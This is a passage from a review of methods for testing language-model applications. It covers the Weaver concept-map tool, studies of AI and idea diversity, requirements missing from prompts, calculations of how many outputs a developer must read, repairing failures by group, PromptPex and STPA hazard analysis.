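Other experiments found stronger effects. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* summarises five experiments by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT significantly reduced the variety of ideas in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. When participants were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), also found that people who work with generative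 AI produce less diverse ideas on average, but it covered only six comparisons, with 1,017 participants in total.

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite. More than 800 people looked at example uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre, and then wrote one of their own. The examples came from earlier participants or from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many ChatGPT examples produced more varied ideas than groups that saw none, though the individual ideas were no more creative.

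One possible reason for the disagreement is that people used the suggestions differently. Ashkinaze's participants read them and then had to write something themselves, whereas people who work with a chatbot can adopt its ideas directly. Weaver is somewhere between the two. Testers can select a suggested concept unchanged, but they see many short phrases chosen to differ from one another, and two testers can expand different parts of the tree. The effect on a team may therefore be milder than with a chatbot that gives everyone the same few answers. However, the students who used Weaver did shift in the same direction, towards violence and away from STEM.

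Yang and colleagues' data could provide a first answer if someone counted the clusters that students on the same subject reached as a group, with and without Weaver. In the meantime, a team could give each member a different seed concept so they don't all start with the same ten suggestions.

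## Two practitioners' projects, and later work on finding requirements

The students in the controlled study were testing someone else's model. To try Weaver on real projects, Yang and colleagues approached researchers they knew who were developing models for software products, and two took part. C1 was writing prompts that make a language model turn transcripts into instructions, and C2 was building a code editor plugin that explains unfamiliar code. Both tasks were so new that neither participant had a suitable dataset for evaluating their prompts.

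The team added Weaver to the notebook software that C1 and C2 already used for their evaluations. Researchers spent about three hours with each of them, giving feedback and discussing possible seed concepts.

### C2 and the choice of a seed

C2 first tried the seeds "challenges for summarizing a code script" and "reasons why people look for code summary". The suggestions were generic and missed C2's main concerns. Thinking this over, C2 realised that the plugin was for novice programmers and that its most important use was explaining code that draws charts. C2 then tried the seed "specific challenges that novice programmers might have in comprehending data visualization code" and found the suggestions much more helpful.

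C2 tested seven concepts, using examples from existing datasets instead of writing new ones with AdaTest. The concepts "different parameters for customization" and "when to use different data visualization APIs" seemed especially new to C2. C2 also said that looking for a good seed had made them state the product's goal explicitly for the first time, although it was too late to redesign the product radically.

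So some of the benefit came before Weaver had produced a useful map. A colleague who asked "Who is this for?" might have had the same effect, though here the generic suggestions made C2 think again.

### C1 and the order of steps

C1 also tested seven concepts with AdaTest and found that the instructions always followed the order of the transcript. This is a problem when the speaker digresses or mentions a step late. For example, if someone explaining a repair says halfway through that you should have switched off the power first, the instructions should start with that. C1 had been working on the project for a while without considering this.

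Weaver also helped C1 with problems they already suspected. C1's vague idea that a useful summary shouldn't take the transcript literally became a more specific one they could test, that the speaker's unspoken reasoning helps to identify which steps matter. Other tests confirmed C1's suspicion that the summaries were too wordy. C1 then experimented with the prompts, such as by adding context about the order of steps, but Yang and colleagues don't report whether the instructions improved.

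The two cases show that Weaver can be useful for tasks without a ready-made dataset, and that people who know their model well can still learn something from it in an afternoon. They can't show that Weaver was necessary. C1 might have noticed the fixed order after three hours of careful testing with any tool, especially with researchers there to discuss the results, and nobody tested for as long without the map. The evidence is also mostly what C1 and C2 said as they worked. They didn't rate the concepts, and the paper doesn't report how many tests failed. That count would have been useful because the students found failures at the same rate with and without Weaver. Yang and colleagues advise care in generalising from two cases.

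### How many outputs a developer has to read

Many developers look for problems by trying inputs and reading the model's outputs. One developer quoted in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) calls their approach "very exploratory, as we mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results". Another developer linked scripted tests to a traceability matrix, a table that matches tests with requirements.

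*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), which appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, is about requirements that developers leave out of their prompts. In its main example, a developer prompts a trip adviser to be friendly and not to make bookings, but doesn't mention visas. The developer may not notice the omission until a border official turns a user away. Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that trial and error reveals only a small part of what a model might do. The paper cites Weaver, which three of its six authors had worked on, as an example of top-down brainstorming.

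A short calculation shows how many outputs a developer may have to read to notice such an omission. An output reveals a missing requirement only if three conditions hold, and Yang, Shi and colleagues give an example of how each can fail. The requirement has to be relevant to the input, and a visa reminder is relevant only to international trips. The model has to violate it, which may happen rarely, as when a trip adviser suggests a dangerous activity. And the developer has to notice, which is difficult if the problem is that the suggested sights are far apart. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that a single output reveals the problem. If that chance is q, then N independent outputs all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − q)^N. A developer who wants to notice the problem with probability p_s therefore has to inspect

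N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

outputs. Suppose the requirement is relevant to 20% of inputs, the model violates it in half of those cases, and the developer always notices. Then q is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. For 95% certainty, N is log(0.05) / log(0.9) = 28.4, so the developer has to read 29 outputs. The other rows of the table apply the formula to less favourable cases.

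| Relevant | Violated when relevant | Noticed when violated | Outputs needed for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 29 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 59 |
| 20% | 5% | 100% | 299 |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 1,197 |

Reading 29 travel plans is tedious but feasible, while reading 1,197 is not feasible, and a developer who changes the prompt or the model may have to start again. The third probability, p_noticed, matters most for testers' bias. If a developer has no idea that some travellers need visas, p_noticed is close to zero and no realistic number of outputs will be enough.

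A tester who has already thought of visas can test only international trips, which raises p_relevant from 20% to 100%. With the other values from the first row unchanged, the formula gives an N of 5 instead of 29. This is probably the strongest numerical argument for not relying on errors alone, but it leaves out how likely brainstorming is to produce the right concept.

### Where 60 requirements came from

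*What Prompts Don't Say* contains some evidence for error analysis. To study what models do when a prompt omits requirements, Yang, Shi and colleagues compiled 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Error analysis, in which GPT-4o criticised the outputs of three smaller models and suggested what was missing, produced 25 of the 60 requirements (41.7%). Another 21 (35%) came from prompts other people had published. Only 14 (23.3%) came from brainstorming, in which GPT-4o listed possible failures without seeing any outputs.

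The study wasn't designed to compare these sources fairly. The team kept every requirement from the published prompts, because a developer had already approved it, but kept the others only if at least one of three annotators selected them as important. They also removed near-duplicates by comparing each requirement with those already on the list, so an idea that came from two sources was counted only for the earlier one. And the brainstorming used a general prompt that told GPT-4o to avoid unrealistic edge cases, rather than Weaver's 25 separate questions, which might have done better or worse.

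The comparison with developers' own prompts is more informative. Only 3 of the 21 requirements from published prompts were conditional, meaning they apply only to some inputs, while 21 of the 39 from error analysis and brainstorming were. One example of a conditional requirement is to warn about weather that could affect the planned activities.

Conditional requirements are also the ones that models are least likely to meet without instructions. The team checked how often outputs satisfied each requirement when the prompt didn't state it, and counted a rate of at least 98% as a success. Models succeeded in 41.1% of cases overall and 65.2% of cases for requirements from published prompts, but only 22.9% for conditional ones. So developers had often written down what the models would have done anyway. They seem to need help finding requirements, whether from a concept map or a systematic look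 at errors.

### Long lists in tests and in prompts

Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models can follow requirements less reliably when a developer puts many of them in one prompt. When a prompt stated a single requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted with one another, but compliance also fell for many that had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%.

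Both models date from 2024. Newer models may well handle 19 requirements better, so the exact figures are out of date, but a long enough list could still cause problems.

Tests don't have this problem, because a developer can check each requirement separately. The team wrote a program that uses these separate checks to search for the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt. It scores each candidate prompt against the full list, including the requirements the prompt leaves out. On prompts that originally stated 19 requirements, the program raised Llama's average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%.

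A concept from Weaver may also be worth turning into a test when the current model already meets it by default, because a later version may not. When the team compared successive versions of the same models, drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A longer list of requirements helps testing more reliably than it helps prompting.

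### Repairing failures in groups

Knowing the requirements may also help developers after a failure, by suggesting what else could go wrong for the same reason. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should plan tests around the conditions of a task instead of repairing one error after another. The position paper, from NVIDIA and the University of Ottawa, was presented at the machine learning conference ICML.

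Chang and colleagues' main example is about driving. In 2023 a car using driver-assistance software hit a parked fire engine. In 2025 a car with what they describe as the same system hit child-sized dummies near a parked school bus. They think the developers repaired the first failure too narrowly, when both failures belong under a condition such as yielding to public service vehicles. The example is only suggestive, since they infer that the first failure was repaired from a lack of later reports about fire engines.

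Their mathematical argument is clearer. Suppose a model fails in M situations, which fall into K groups of equal size. In each round, one of the M situations comes up at random, and if the model still fails there, the developers attempt a repair. They can repair that failure alone, with probability of success p_R, or try to repair its whole group, with a lower probability p_P. The expected number of rounds until no failures remain is

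one at a time: (M / p_R) × H_M

by group: (K / p_P) × H_K

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. To see where the first formula comes from, suppose s failures remain. The next round hits one of them with probability s/M, and the repair works with probability p_R, so the next successful repair takes M / (s × p_R) rounds on average. Adding these waits for every s from M down to 1 gives the formula. The same reasoning applied to groups gives the second.

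For example, if there are 1,000 failures in 50 groups, with p_R = 0.8 and p_P = 0.4, repairing failures one at a time takes about 9,360 rounds. Repairing them by group takes about 560, even though a group repair is only half as likely to succeed. Most of the difference comes from waiting for the last failures to turn up. The first 500 single repairs take about 870 rounds, while the last one alone takes 1,250. In this example, repairing by group would still be faster if it worked only 3% of the time.

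This result concerns repair. Even the group method starts only after a failure, so the formulas don't show that planning tests in advance finds more failures. They also assume that all situations are equally likely, that repairs never break anything else, and that the developers know the correct groups. Chang and colleagues treat finding the groups as an open problem and suggest that language models could extract them from documents such as safety requirements.

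A concept map could supply candidate groups, but Weaver links concepts by meaning, not by what causes a model to fail. Racial slurs and misspelt racial slurs would probably be close together on the map, yet a detector might miss the first because it hasn't learned the words and the second because of the spelling. If every failure had its own cause, K would equal M, and in the example above repairing by group would take twice as long as repairing failures one at a time.

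### Starting from the prompt, or from possible harms

Some tools start from something more specific than the name of a task. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) derives tests from the text of a prompt. A language model extracts rules for the output, such as the rule that a program for labelling parts of speech should return only the label. It then writes the opposite of each rule and uses both versions to generate test inputs. The opposite of the labelling rule led to a test with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might make a model return more than one label. On 22 prompts, PromptPex's tests produced more rule violations in all four models tested than tests from a language model given a detailed request for good ones.

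PromptPex needs less effort from the tester than Weaver, but it mostly tests what the developer has already written down. On average, 89% of its rules came from the prompt. Some of the others filled gaps in the prompt, such as whether a news classifier may return several categories. If a developer's prompt for a trip adviser never mentions visas, PromptPex probably won't test for them. Weaver could suggest visas before a prompt exists, and PromptPex could generate tests once the developer has added the requirement to the prompt.

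Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, start with the people a product could harm. They adapt STPA, a method from safety engineering, and use GPT-4o to help with each step. An analyst lists the stakeholders, what each could lose, and the hazards (conditions that could lead to those losses). Negating a hazard gives a requirement. For an app that recommends hiking trails, one hazard was recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, so the requirement was that the app not recommend them. With Weaver, by contrast, the tester has to write the requirement.

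The analyst then designs safeguards and looks for ways they could fail. The safeguards can be outside the model, such as a dashboard for monitoring the app and a person responsible for checking that someone reads it. Weaver's tests cover only the model's behaviour, so they would not reveal that nobody reads the dashboard.

Hong and colleagues illustrated the method with this one app and didn't compare developers who used the method with developers who didn't. The example shows how quickly such lists grow. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, but many were similar, and the researchers had to supervise merging them into 50. They then designed safeguards for three of those 50.
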